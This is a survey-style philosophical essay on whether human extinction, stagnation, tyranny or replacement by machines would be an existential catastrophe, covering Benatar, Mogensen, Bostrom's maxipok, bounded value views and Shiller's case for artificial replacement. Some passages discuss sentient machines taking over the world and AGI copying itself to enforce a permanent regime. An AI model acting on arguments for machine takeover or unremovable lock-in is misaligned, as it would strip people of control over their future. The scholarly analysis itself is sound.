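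Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on his own working paper, which rejects the inference that extinction would be better because happy lives add exactly zero value and miserable lives subtract value. Happy lives cannot all add exactly zero. If adding a mildly happy person left the world exactly as good as before, and adding a very happy person instead did too, the two additions would be equally good, but the second is plainly better. So a happy life must be neutral in a looser sense, in which adding it makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. We then can't count the happy lives as zeros and subtract the miserable ones, so a future with many happy people and a few wretched ones may not be worse than no future at all. This removes the argument that extinction would be better, but it does not show that extinction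 would be worse.

David Benatar, a philosopher who argues that it is wrong to have children, starts from a different asymmetry. He holds that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but he treats their absences differently. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it. Never existing is therefore better than a life that contains pain, because it avoids the pain and deprives nobody of the pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence harms anyone whose life contains any pain, however good the rest is.

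On Benatar's premises, E is a disaster mainly because the trillions of happy people have also been harmed by being born, though each much less than the people in agony. He thinks death is usually bad for people who already exist, so he distinguishes an extinction in which people stop having children from one in which something kills them. A is the second kind, so Benatar could deplore the deaths and still welcome the fact that nobody comes after.

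An obvious objection to Benatar's asymmetry is that it uses two standards. If the absence of pain can be good even when it is good for nobody, the absence of pleasure could be bad even when it is bad for nobody. Benatar replies that his asymmetry explains judgements most of us already make. We think we should avoid creating a child who would suffer terribly, but not that we must create happy ones, and we don't grieve for the happy people missing from an empty island. But those judgements don't require his asymmetry. Mogensen thinks Benatar's argument involves a similar mistake about neutrality, and a looser neutrality would explain our indifference to the empty island without implying that every birth is a harm.

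Suffering-focused views need neither asymmetry. Their defenders can agree that happy lives make the world better and hold that the worst suffering matters much more. On the strictest version, no amount of happiness makes up for it, so E is far worse than A. If E has eight trillion inhabitants, eight billion of them are in agony, as many people as are alive today. On a milder version, the verdict depends on how much more heavily suffering counts than happiness. If a life of agony is again ten times as bad as a very happy life is good, E is worse than extinction only if suffering counts about a hundred times as heavily as happiness. "Strong priority" could mean more or less than that, so people who call themselves suffering-focused could disagree about whether E is worse than extinction.

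Mogensen's *The Weight of Suffering* argues for the strict version from premises that are more ordinary than its conclusion. The first is that some population of people in torment is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that adding happy people makes things worse overall if enough of these slightly bad lives come with them. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh any happy population, however large. By the first, the tormented population is worse than that number of slightly bad lives, so it must outweigh the happy population too. No amount of happiness would therefore compensate for the torment.

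The first premise is the most open to challenge. Torment for a million people seems less bad than slightly milder torment for a hundred million, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that the original torment is less bad than an immense number of lives just below the point of being worth living. The same reasoning applied to happiness leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and a defender of the total view has to accept it in both cases. People who reject it for happiness will find it hard to insist on it for suffering, so they have some reason to take Mogensen's conclusion seriously.

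R. N. Smart's famous 1958 objection to the strict view is that if only reducing suffering matters, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. Outcome A is very close to Smart's case. On the strictest view, it is better than even outcome F, the common-sense utopia, where a little suffering remains. Some defenders reply that reducing suffering has strong but not absolute priority, which is enough to put F above A. Others separate the Good from the right and deny that anyone may use the weapon, but their view still implies that the world would be better off if it went off by accident.

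Greaves's formula fails for an evaluator who expects the future to contain more bad than good in this sense. But that evaluator could hardly deny that locking in E would be a catastrophe if the alternative were F.

### The argument from animals

Greaves notes that some people, including Todd May (2018) and Benatar (2015), think early extinction would be an improvement even on the total view, because of what humans do to other species. The argument is that, if we count the welfare of animals along with ours, the harm we do them, above all through farming and habitat destruction, exceeds the good in human lives. This requires no special theory of suffering or of unborn people.

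One reply is that humans have more to lose. Greaves argues that we have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and that we are the only species with a realistic prospect of settling other parts of the universe. The first point is relevant, but the suffering of enough animals could still outweigh human well-being. The second could support either side, since people who settle other planets might take factory farms with them.

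Another reply is that extinction would leave wild animals to hunger, disease and predators, and would remove the only species that might help them. A critic can answer that humans have had a long time to start helping animals and have mostly harmed them instead. Unlike the other disputes, this one is largely about what humans are likely to do. Someone who believes extinction would be better would no longer have reason to think so if they came to expect a future like F, in which animals suffer very little, even if their values stayed the same. The description of E mentions no animals, so the argument doesn't change what the total view implies about E.

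### Reasons that do not depend on future welfare

Many people feel that extinction would be terrible for reasons that have little to do with the number of happy lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed one such reason in his afterlife conjecture, where the "afterlife" is other people's lives after our own deaths. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, summarises the conjecture as the claim that much of how we value things depends on assuming that humanity will go on. Scheffler imagines someone who will live to a normal age but knows that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. Working on a cure for cancer, or on a building meant to last, might well seem pointless to this person.

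People already know that humanity will end eventually, and few worry about it. Scheffler's defenders can answer that a very distant end leaves time to find and use the cure. That seems right, but it also limits what the conjecture can show. In A, the last people have no warning, so they never lose heart. At most, some of their projects turn out to have been futile. That loss is real, but it is confined to a generation or two and is much smaller than the case for reducing existential risk requires.

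Other reasons concern humanity itself. Frick holds that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a wonder of nature. He thinks that responding properly to that value requires being disposed to ensure humanity's survival. In later work, Scheffler also argues that we have reason to extend the chain of generations whether or not we are attached to it. Kaczmarek and Beard (2020) instead appeal to the grave sacrifices that earlier people made for posterity, which will be worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living.

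*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) argues against all of these. It considers an indefinitely long future in which every life is barely worth living, which is presumably better than extinction, and another in which every life is barely *not* worth living, which is presumably worse than extinction. Making one life at a time slightly worse turns the first future into the second, and somewhere along the way survival stops being better than extinction.

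If only welfare counts, the change comes at the halfway point, where the good and bad lives balance. Someone who also gives humanity final value must put the change somewhere else. If it comes one life past the halfway point, Fanciullo says, that final value amounts to no more than the difference between a barely good life and a barely bad one. If it comes much later, nothing explains why it comes at that life rather than the next.

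A defender might say that around the middle the two outcomes are only imprecisely equal. Fanciullo uses Parfit's example of Einstein and Bach. Neither was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, since one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. This is the looser neutrality again, and Fanciullo thinks it leaves a similar problem. Survival still has to change from imprecisely equal to plainly worse at some life, and the choice of that life looks just as arbitrary.

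He concedes that this doesn't prove the views false, because there might be a fact about where the line falls that we can't discover. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because it would count against weighing any two unlike things. Nobody can say exactly how much pain a great symphony is worth, but we don't conclude that symphonies are worth nothing. Counting only welfare gives a tidy answer here because the lives in the example are all slightly good or slightly bad by the same amount. In E, where agony has to be weighed against great happiness, people who count only welfare also have to choose an equally arbitrary exchange rate.

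Fanciullo later narrowed his criticism in *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025). He separates "outright" value views from "conditional" ones and concludes that the recent objections count against outright views, while many conditional views can avoid them entirely. A conditional view might be that humanity's existence has great value of its own, but only if human lives are good on balance. The change would then come just past the halfway point even if the added value were large, because all of it would vanish at once when the condition failed. The drawback is that, at that point, making one life slightly worse would eliminate something enormously valuable. Fanciullo says that conditional views have problems of their own and still face a challenge.

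In *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2025, Owen Clifton criticised another alternative to the utilitarian case for postponing extinction, some philosophers' suggestion that what matters is the continuation of rational activity. He argues that it faces stronger forms of two complaints about the utilitarian case. The first is that many people think we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. Clifton says we likewise have reason to make people rational but not to create rational people. The second complaint is that a dystopia with a large enough population may contain more total happiness than a utopia, so total happiness can't explain why losing the utopia would be terrible and losing the dystopia would not.

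On most of these views, A is worse than the deaths alone would make it, because it also ends something worth keeping or leaves past sacrifices unrewarded. How much worse is hard to say. The first of Parfit's gaps contains 7.84 billion more deaths than the second. Frick could agree with him that the second gap is larger, but only if humanity's final value exceeds the value of that many lives, and nobody has shown how to make that comparison. In E, humanity survives and most people flourish, so on an outright view E is better than extinction unless the agony outweighs both the happiness and the added value of survival. On the conditional view sketched above, if the agony of one person in a thousand outweighed the happiness of the rest, the lives would no longer be good on balance, so humanity's survival would add nothing to set against the suffering.

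## What makes a surviving civilisation viable and good enough

Many people would say that the value of humanity's survival depends on more than whether lives are good on balance. They want humanity to survive but disagree about what a civilisation is for, and so about which surviving civilisations have failed.

| Conception | What civilisation is for | What would permanently defeat it |
|---|---|---|
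| Technological maturity | Gaining the knowledge and power to make the most of what the universe offers | Never gaining them, or wasting them for good |
| Ecological permanence | Supporting enough people, with enough wealth, for a long time | Using up what the Earth cannot replace |
| Self-government | Letting people run their own affairs, at nobody's mercy | A ruler or system that nobody can remove |
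| Continuity | Carrying on the projects, cultures and faiths that earlier people began | A break after which nobody carries them on |

Most people care about more than one of these, but considering them separately makes it easier to see why someone judges outcome B, the peaceful billion years on Earth, or outcome C, the dictatorship with comfortable subjects, as they do.

### Technological maturity

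Bostrom values technology only as a means. Besides calculating that there could be vast numbers of good lives, he argues that humanity may be confused about what is good and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. It should therefore protect and improve its ability to recognise value and act on it. That would take much better knowledge and judgement, better coordination, more technology and resources, and values that have not been corrupted in the process.

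The arithmetic and the argument from ignorance lead to different conclusions about a civilisation that could settle the galaxy but prefers to stay at home. Bostrom counts a civilisation as technologically mature if it could easily and quickly develop the relevant technologies, whether or not it uses them. These people have kept their options open, so they have not stagnated. But if they never leave, then by the arithmetic they lose nearly as much as the people in B, and Bostrom would have to reclassify them as a flawed realisation. B fails by both arguments, because its people stay on Earth and could not leave if they changed their minds.

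Bostrom also thinks that someone with a person-affecting view has reason to care about this. Once technology can repair bodies indefinitely or run minds on computers, a person's lifespan depends mainly on the physical resources they control. So the people alive when progress stops in B may lose extremely long lives of their own, as well as descendants they would never have met.

C is harder to classify. Bostrom mentions surveillance and neurochemical manipulation as techniques that might make a regime impossible to overthrow. If such a regime blocked new technology, C would be a case of stagnation, but a dictator might want progress. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a stable dictatorship could apparently be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wants. A dictator who filled the galaxies with happy subjects would achieve much of what Bostrom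 hopes for, at least on his simplifying assumptions about value. On those assumptions, the subjects' lack of any say matters only because nobody can correct the dictator's mistakes.

### Lasting within ecological limits

The economist Herman Daly spent decades arguing for an economy that deliberately stops growing. In *Towards A Steady-State Economy* (2008), he compared it to the Earth, whose surface and mass do not grow and which gives off as much energy as it receives. The Earth has still changed a great deal, and a steady-state economy likewise stays the same size while its contents improve.

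In the Architectural League's *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy*, the goal is a constant, sufficient stock of real wealth and people, sustained for a long time. The essay distinguishes this from a depression, in which an economy built to grow shrinks instead. Growth eventually defeats the goal because it does more harm than good in a world that is already full, and shrinkage does so because it soon becomes self-destructive.

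B comes close to this ideal. Its people have enough, share it fairly and keep this up for as long as the planet allows. Daly's most likely complaint would be about the frozen technology, since a steady state limits the quantity of goods and people but not what people know. Frozen technology might also be hard to sustain, because as the better ores run out, people have to process more material and use more energy to get the same amount of metal. But B lasts by stipulation, so its people must have solved this problem before progress stopped.

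Even if Bostrom and Daly agreed on every fact about B, they would still disagree about whether a civilisation should aim for enough or for as much as possible. "Enough" is a value judgement too, because someone has to say what the stock of wealth and people should be sufficient for.

C also passes if the regime lives within its ecological means. A permanent regime might even enforce ecological limits more reliably than a democracy. Few environmentalists would welcome that conclusion, which suggests that they also rely on some other idea of what civilisation is for.

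### Self-government and freedom from domination

For someone who cares most about self-government, C is a failure. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), describes freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not they ever do. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, the health and contentment of C's subjects do not justify the regime.

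B passes because its people live together fairly and no regime holds them back. They can't settle other planets because they lack suitable rockets, which doesn't count as domination.

Domination can become permanent before anyone notices. In one example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a dictator whose rule is at first secure for only ten years uses that time to develop the means of ruling for twenty more, and within those twenty years obtains artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI systems could then enforce the regime's rules indefinitely by copying themselves exactly, keeping backups in many places and reloading old versions to check that their goals had not drifted.

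A democracy could use the same methods to lock in an excellent constitution. Someone who values self-government should worry about that too, because later generations would live under rules they never chose and could not amend. The article recommends reauthorisation clauses in major international agreements, so that people have to decide again whether to keep the agreements.

How much is lost in C depends on how freedom combines with other goods. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of several factors. Suppose the factors are health, comfort, security, enjoyment and self-government. A good free society scores 0.9 out of 1 on each, and C scores the same except for 0.05 on self-government. If value is the average of the scores, C is worth 0.73 and the free society 0.9. Someone who had been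 confident of the free society would lose about 19% of the value they expected, far too little for an existential catastrophe. If value is the product, C is worth 0.03 and the free society 0.59, so the loss is about 94%, which is enough even if the catastrophe threshold α is 90%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. The comparison works best for goods that nobody can enjoy without the others. Depression can spoil food and friendship, but most of C's subjects do not miss their freedom and presumably enjoy their food. To justify multiplying, a critic of C has to hold that comfort is worth little when it comes from an unaccountable ruler, which someone who finds C tolerable will deny.

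### The continuity of cultures and faiths

In the 1989 passage that Bostrom quotes, Robert Adams describes the future of humanity as a vast project, or network of overlapping projects, that people generally share. It includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the pursuit of science and philosophy, the arts, and the traditions that people happen to belong to. It also includes our interest in our grandchildren and the hope that they will have grandchildren to care about. Adams thought that we owe this project some loyalty, and that visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect.

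In B, most of this continues for far longer than any tradition has lasted so far. The main exception is science. Adams called the search for knowledge potentially endless, but with technology frozen, physicists might never get the instruments they need. Composers, historians and philosophers could continue their work. On Adams's view, B has lost something important, but much less than most of the project.

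C could preserve every temple and folk song and still break the continuity, if people only performed the traditions their rulers had chosen for them. The pursuit of a more just society would also end, because C's subjects cannot take part in it. Someone who cared only about the survival of rituals and languages might be satisfied with C, but the loyalty to a shared project that Adams describes seems to require more.

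A person may be loyal to one tradition without caring about the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on most religious views, there is already reason to see the present world as a moral catastrophe, since most people follow the wrong faith or none. Further technological progress might continue to erode traditional and spiritual ways of living, and a believer who fears this might welcome B's frozen technology. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many people in the past thought it crucial that their own religion, nation or empire dominate. At most one of these hopes can come true, so any lasting future will permanently disappoint nearly everyone who has ever held one.

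Such a person might not approve of outcome F, the common-sense utopia, either. People in F can choose among many cultures, so they can also abandon the one they were born into, and a faith could die out without anyone having done anything wrong.

### How good a surviving future has to be

People who care only about welfare can also disagree over "enough" versus "as much as possible". Bounded views put an upper limit on how good a future can be, however many good things it contains, while unbounded views set no such limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a simple example of a bounded view, in which we add up everyone's welfare, as on the total view, and then apply a function that always rises but levels off below a ceiling. Each additional happy life still makes the world better, but by less and less.

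To compare such views, Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a "best feasible future", which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, at 1. A future is worth 0.8 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

In one of their illustrations, F is worth 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. On an unbounded view that simply adds up welfare, F's value could be much lower. With a hundred billion people alive at a time, F would contain 10²⁰ years of life if it lasted a billion years. That is a hundred times as many as B, but only one part in 10¹⁴ of Bostrom's lower bound for biological human life in the reachable universe. Making each life in F ten times as good as a life in B would barely change that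 fraction. Someone who calls B an existential catastrophe because of its size therefore has to say almost the same of F, even though people in F are wonderfully happy, free and at peace.

If F includes mature technology, it also avoids stagnation, and it would have to be a flawed realisation in Bostrom's scheme. Bostrom calls such futures "dismally" flawed, which would be an odd description of F in ordinary English.

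Locking in F would be an existential catastrophe on some views and would greatly increase expected value on others. The figures in MacAskill's *Better Futures* imply that humanity can expect about 8% of the best feasible value. An unbounded evaluator who accepted that figure and valued F at 0.0001 would lose more than 99.8% of expected value if F became certain and permanent. For a bounded evaluator who valued F at 0.8 and had expected a future worth 0.4, the same event would double expected value, which is enough for a eucatastrophe by Greaves's measure.

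Common sense supports the bounded evaluator. *Beyond Existential Risk* appeals to the intuition that no future is so good that we should give up a guaranteed F for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On the head count above, a best feasible future would be at least 10¹⁴ times as good as F, so the gamble would be at least a hundred billion times as good as the guarantee. Someone with an unbounded view can still say it would be wrong to risk everyone's life this way, but they would have to hope for the gamble rather than the guarantee.

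### Why a ceiling may not be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless conclude that most plausible bounded views are "fussy", meaning they count very few of the likely futures as mostly great. F's high score depends on what the ceiling applies to.

If it applies to the value of the whole universe, the amount of value elsewhere matters. The universe may well contain a vast number of alien civilisations. If so, humanity can add only a tiny fraction to the total. A curve that levels off is almost straight over a short stretch, so within the range that humanity can affect, twice as much good would be about twice as valuable, and F would again be worth almost nothing.

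The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. But such a view can rank one option above another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Another problem arises if we apply the ceiling to good things alone, apply a similar floor to bad things, and then add the results. If a utopia around a single star gets more than halfway to the ceiling, a star system full of suffering gets more than halfway to the floor. A civilisation spread over the 10²² stars within reach would contain that much suffering if one part in 10²² of it went wrong, and it could then never be mostly great, however good the rest was.

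Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this, but has another implausible result. If happiness exactly cancelled out suffering across millions of galaxies, the whole would be no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great.

A floor on badness is implausible. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia", a future in which all the resources of the solar system go into supporting beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. An infernotopia ten times as large is plausibly ten times as bad, whereas making F ten times as large doesn't seem to make it nearly ten times as good. If goodness has a ceiling near F and badness has no floor, the worst future that humanity could create is more than 10²² times as bad as F is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make humanity's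 survival bad in expectation. This is an awkward result for bounded views, which people adopt partly to keep tiny probabilities from determining their decisions.

These arguments show how hard it is to find a formula that gives F a high score and gets other cases right, but they do not show that F is far from the best. Someone more confident about F than about any formula could reasonably keep their judgement of F and continue looking for a formula.

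Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, tries to justify the ceiling. It starts from an unattractive feature of the total view. With fixed resources, the best future on that view consists entirely of copies of whichever mind produces the most welfare per unit of resources. MacAskill compares a world of varied, excellent lives with one of the same size in which everyone lives an identical copy of the best of those lives, and the varied world seems better.

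Two principles that seem harmless imply the opposite. Suppose we raise everyone in the varied world to the welfare level of its happiest inhabitant. This is better for nearly everyone and worse for nobody, so by the first principle it makes the world better. The improved world has the same number of people at each welfare level as the world of copies. By the second principle, only those numbers matter, so the two worlds are equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world.

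MacAskill instead imagines all possible kinds of experience laid out on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its point on the wheel and a small area around it, and each near-copy adds less light than the one before. Value has a ceiling because the wheel's area is limited. In a toy version with nine cells, each contributing at most 1, the value of a world of copies stays below 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

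F's many cultures would give it a lot of variety, but it would not come near this ceiling. MacAskill thinks that approaching it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. In one of his examples, getting more than halfway to the limit for a single kind takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. Over a billion years, F would contain about 10¹⁸ lives. Even if each life included a million kinds of experience that nobody else ever had, F would contain 10²⁴ kinds, each far below its limit. At this scale the view gives almost exactly the same results as the total view, so F again falls far short.

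MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his own proposal concerns suffering. If each additional near-copy of the same suffering also matters less, then in a world that already contains enough of it, adding a vast amount more could be acceptable for the sake of one life barely worth living. He sees no alternative that avoids every conclusion of this sort.

### The maxipok rule

Bostrom offers a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that avoids most of these questions. People who want to act for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This differs from the better-known maximin principle, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. A disaster from space could kill everyone whatever we do, so following maximin would mean choosing as if extinction were imminent.

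Bostrom says that maxipok is not absolutely valid, since there are moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He recommends it as a rule of thumb because altruism is scarce and people waste much of it on projects that achieve little. One counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb, so *Beyond Existential Risk* tests the weaker claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any option that is nearly best overall is also nearly best at reducing existential risk.

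The article uses "Dichotomy" for the assumption that futures are either very good or nearly worthless, and that nothing we do can produce anything in between. If this were true, all OK outcomes would be worth about the same, and only their probability would matter. One defence of the assumption is that any reasonably good civilisation will end up with good values. Another is that value has an upper limit, and most futures in which civilisation survives come close to it. For this second defence to work, the limit has to be low enough for most of those futures to approach it, but high enough that humanity has not nearly reached it already, or there would be little left to protect.

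Dichotomy can also follow from assuming that F is nearly worthless. Suppose the best possible use of resources produces over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. Then a future society either devotes its resources to that use or achieves almost nothing by comparison, however pleasant it is to live in.

The evidence for such a gap is weak. One survey asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense, and over half said the first was at least twice as intense. But the perceived brightness of a light or loudness of a sound rises only with the logarithm of its physical strength, and pleasure may work in a similar way. People's choices also count against a large gap. A guarantee of ten years as good as the best moments of one's life so far seems at least as attractive as a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience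 and otherwise ten years of nothing much. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as those moments, the gamble should seem better. But we may prefer the guarantee only because we can't imagine an experience that good.

*Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on whether the gap exists, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill had thought it likely a few months earlier. Even a huge gap would not establish Dichotomy if groups with different values divide space among themselves. If one group controlled 30% of the resources and put them to the best use, while everyone else produced almost nothing of value, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. Helping that group get 31% of the resources would improve the future without preventing any existential catastrophe.

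### The Strong World Government case

The article's main example against maxipok, "Strong World Government", is the bargain described earlier, in which removing a 1% risk of extinction permanently costs 5% of the future's value. The loss comes from less cultural and moral diversity as well as more authoritarian control. A formula in the article separates the two effects. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the government, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities with the government. The change in expected value is

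ΔEV = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in how good the future will be without one. If K₀ is 1, the case gives

ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Maxipok takes only the first term into account, so it favours the government.

The 1% risk is an estimate that people could in principle check against evidence about terrorists and bioweapons, but the 5% loss is a value judgement. If d is the fraction of value lost, the government's net benefit is 0.01 − d, so the verdict reverses for anyone who puts the loss of diversity and freedom below 1%. Someone who puts it at 0.5% would count the government as a gain of 0.005. Someone who thinks that permanent authoritarian control destroys half the value of the future would count it as a loss of 0.49, and would refuse it even if it removed a 40%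 risk of extinction. A 5% loss would be worth accepting, however, if the government removed a 10% risk of extinction.

Two evaluators who agree about how people would live can still reach opposite verdicts if only one of them treats value as bounded. Suppose the government lowers total welfare by 5%, and the bounded evaluator converts welfare into value with the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1. If total welfare would otherwise have been 3 on this scale, its value falls from 0.995 to 0.993. This is a loss of less than 0.2% of the future's value, well below the break-even point, so the bounded evaluator should support the government. An evaluator who counts welfare without a ceiling sees a loss of the full 5% and should oppose it.

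The calculation also assumes that the loss is permanent. Some people think that the effects of everything short of extinction, including dictatorships and world wars, eventually disappear. They should ignore the second term and vote for the government. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. It says lock-in could come from AI systems that enforce a constitution forever, or from the settlement of space. The distances between stars may make a star system easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker, so whoever settles it first could keep it, along with their values and form of government.

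The loss might not be permanent, however. Suppose the government stayed in place until the danger from bioweapons had passed, and people then had some chance of dissolving it. A century or so of poorer life would hardly matter in a very long future, so almost all of the expected loss would come from the chance that they failed to dissolve it. If that chance were below one in five, the expected loss would be below 1%, and the government would be worth having.

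## Whether replacement by posthumans or machines is a loss

People who agree about almost everything else disagree about Outcome D, in which sentient machines take over the world and the last humans die out. Two evaluators may both think that early extinction and permanent tyranny would be terrible, and that the machines in D enjoy their lives. But they have different views about what a successor has to inherit from us, so one regards D as the loss of everything worth protecting, while the other thinks of the machines as humanity's children.

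Three variants of D help separate the possible answers. In the first, the machines are just as capable but have no experiences. In the second, they kill everyone to take our place. In the third, people agree to be replaced, and humanity dwindles over many generations without anyone dying early.

### Successors who can live well

Greaves rejects defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, partly because the species itself is not what matters. Enhanced humans, machines or a mutated competitor species could replace *Homo sapiens*. In her view, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors share the two properties that make humans special, intelligence and sentience. The machines in D meet this condition because they are both intelligent and sentient.

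In a footnote she relaxes even this condition. She says it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings fare well throughout the long future. Machines that felt nothing could bring this about by creating beings that feel, and human extinction would then not have to be a catastrophe.

Under the expected-value test, the machines don't have to match us for D to avoid being an existential catastrophe. If humanity's future is worth 100 in expectation and extinction is worth 0, D is an existential catastrophe only if the machine civilisation is worth less than 10 when the catastrophe threshold α is 90%, or less than 50 when α is 50%. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁴ years of experience in Bostrom's larger estimate belong to minds that run on computers, so on the total view the machines could easily surpass us, and D might be a eucatastrophe.

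Other views of welfare give different results. On a strict person-affecting view, the machines' happiness does not count in D's favour, so only the effects of the change on people who already exist matter. On the strictest suffering-focused view, D is worse than painless extinction because, although most of the machines' experiences are good, the rest would add up to a great deal of misery in a civilisation that size.

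Ord sets another condition, moral agency. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. He would count any new kinds of moral agents we gave rise to as part of humanity. A machine could be clever and happy without responding to moral arguments, and the description of D doesn't specify whether its machines respond to them. If they don't, D could meet Greaves's condition and still destroy what Ord wants to protect.

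### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) goes further and argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once we can build creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently.

He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires, which we have because evolution favoured our ancestors' survival over their well-being.

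The moral part of Shiller's argument begins with a principle that many people accept. We should not benefit ourselves in ways that harm future generations far more than they help us, even if our choice also changes who will be born. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even though the people who suffer may owe their existence to that decision. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept its positive counterpart, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us.

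When a choice determines who will exist, it makes no particular future person worse off. This undermines the obvious objection that making people worse off is wrong but failing to make them better off is not. In such a choice, a rule against lowering well-being can only be a rule against choosing the population with less of it, which is also a rule in favour of choosing the one with more.

Resources are limited, and the land and energy that support humans could instead support artificial creatures with better lives. Shiller therefore concludes that "the good and decent thing" would be for our species to replace itself. He rules out force and suicide, would let anyone have natural children, and imagines humanity gradually dying out in comfort alongside its artificial offspring.

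This argument doesn't need the total view, because it can compare two sets of successors without asking whether a larger population is better. Shiller also answers several objections. If struggle and failure make a life richer, he says, we could build creatures that struggle as much as is good for them. He argues against improving humans instead, since evolved bodies are hard to repair and would still need food and space. He also argues that replacing humans need not make the world less diverse, because artificial creatures could vary far more than we do and a few small human communities could remain.

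If those communities did remain, humanity would not die out, and the dispute would be about who gets most of the resources. The more serious difficulty is the harm to us. Shiller takes the comfort of the last generations into account, but he treats their attachment to humanity as a bias like favouritism towards one's own race or sex. If people's projects depend on there being humans after them, as Scheffler's afterlife conjecture suggests, losing those later humans may be among the greatest losses they could suffer. Their artificial offspring could finish some of these projects, such as a cathedral, but would have no use for others, such as a cure for cancer.

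### Judging from a human standpoint

In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended our special concern for other humans against the charge of speciesism, a supposed prejudice in favour of one's own species. A set of university teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice”*, includes one of his examples. If we hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, that alone is a reason to help, and we don't first ask how intelligent or sensitive the person is.

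Williams thought that nothing is important to the universe, humans included, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which our concern for ourselves could be a mistake. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. He thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?", which Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes in discussing a hostile invasion.

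A racist could ask the same question. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against this comparison and other objections from Julian Savulescu, who argued that parents should select the child with the best expected life, a principle Shiller extends to artificial children. According to Grau, Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams relies on internalism, a disputable theory that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about.

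Williams answered the comparison with racism by arguing that racists seldom offer skin colour alone as a reason. They usually make up facts about the people they despise, whereas people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason and stand by it. This explains how the two attitudes differ in practice better than it explains why favouring humans is justified.

On Williams's view, humans may resist D even if they admit that the machines live well. But we can't infer from his view how large the loss would be. It is also harder to identify two sides in D than in an alien invasion, because humans built the machines, and someone who thinks of the machines as descendants may see only one side.

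### Keeping valuable things that already exist

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things in general, even when we could replace them with something of greater value. A librarian with this bias would not burn an old manuscript to make room for a slightly better new one. We may value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for how much value it has. We may also value it because of its special relation to us. Cohen adds, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given.

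The review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Cohen's bias as non-absolute, so a large enough improvement could justify a replacement. Suppose a conservative would keep humanity unless its successors were worth ten times as much. If the alternative to D were outcome B, the peaceful billion years on Earth, then by Bostrom's estimates a machine civilisation that filled the reachable universe would contain 10³⁶ times as many years of experience. A conservative who valued futures by that measure would accept the replacement. If humans could have settled space too, the machines might be only slightly better, and the conservative would keep humanity.

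Whether replacement is a loss also depends on the reason for the bias. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting versions, raises problems for the first two, and suggests that the object-affecting version can solve them. As its name suggests, this version resembles a person-affecting view extended to valuable things. Its implications for D depend on which valuable thing is at stake. If it is each living human, gradual replacement destroys nothing, since everyone lives out their life. Replacement is a loss on this view only if the thing worth keeping is humanity as a whole.

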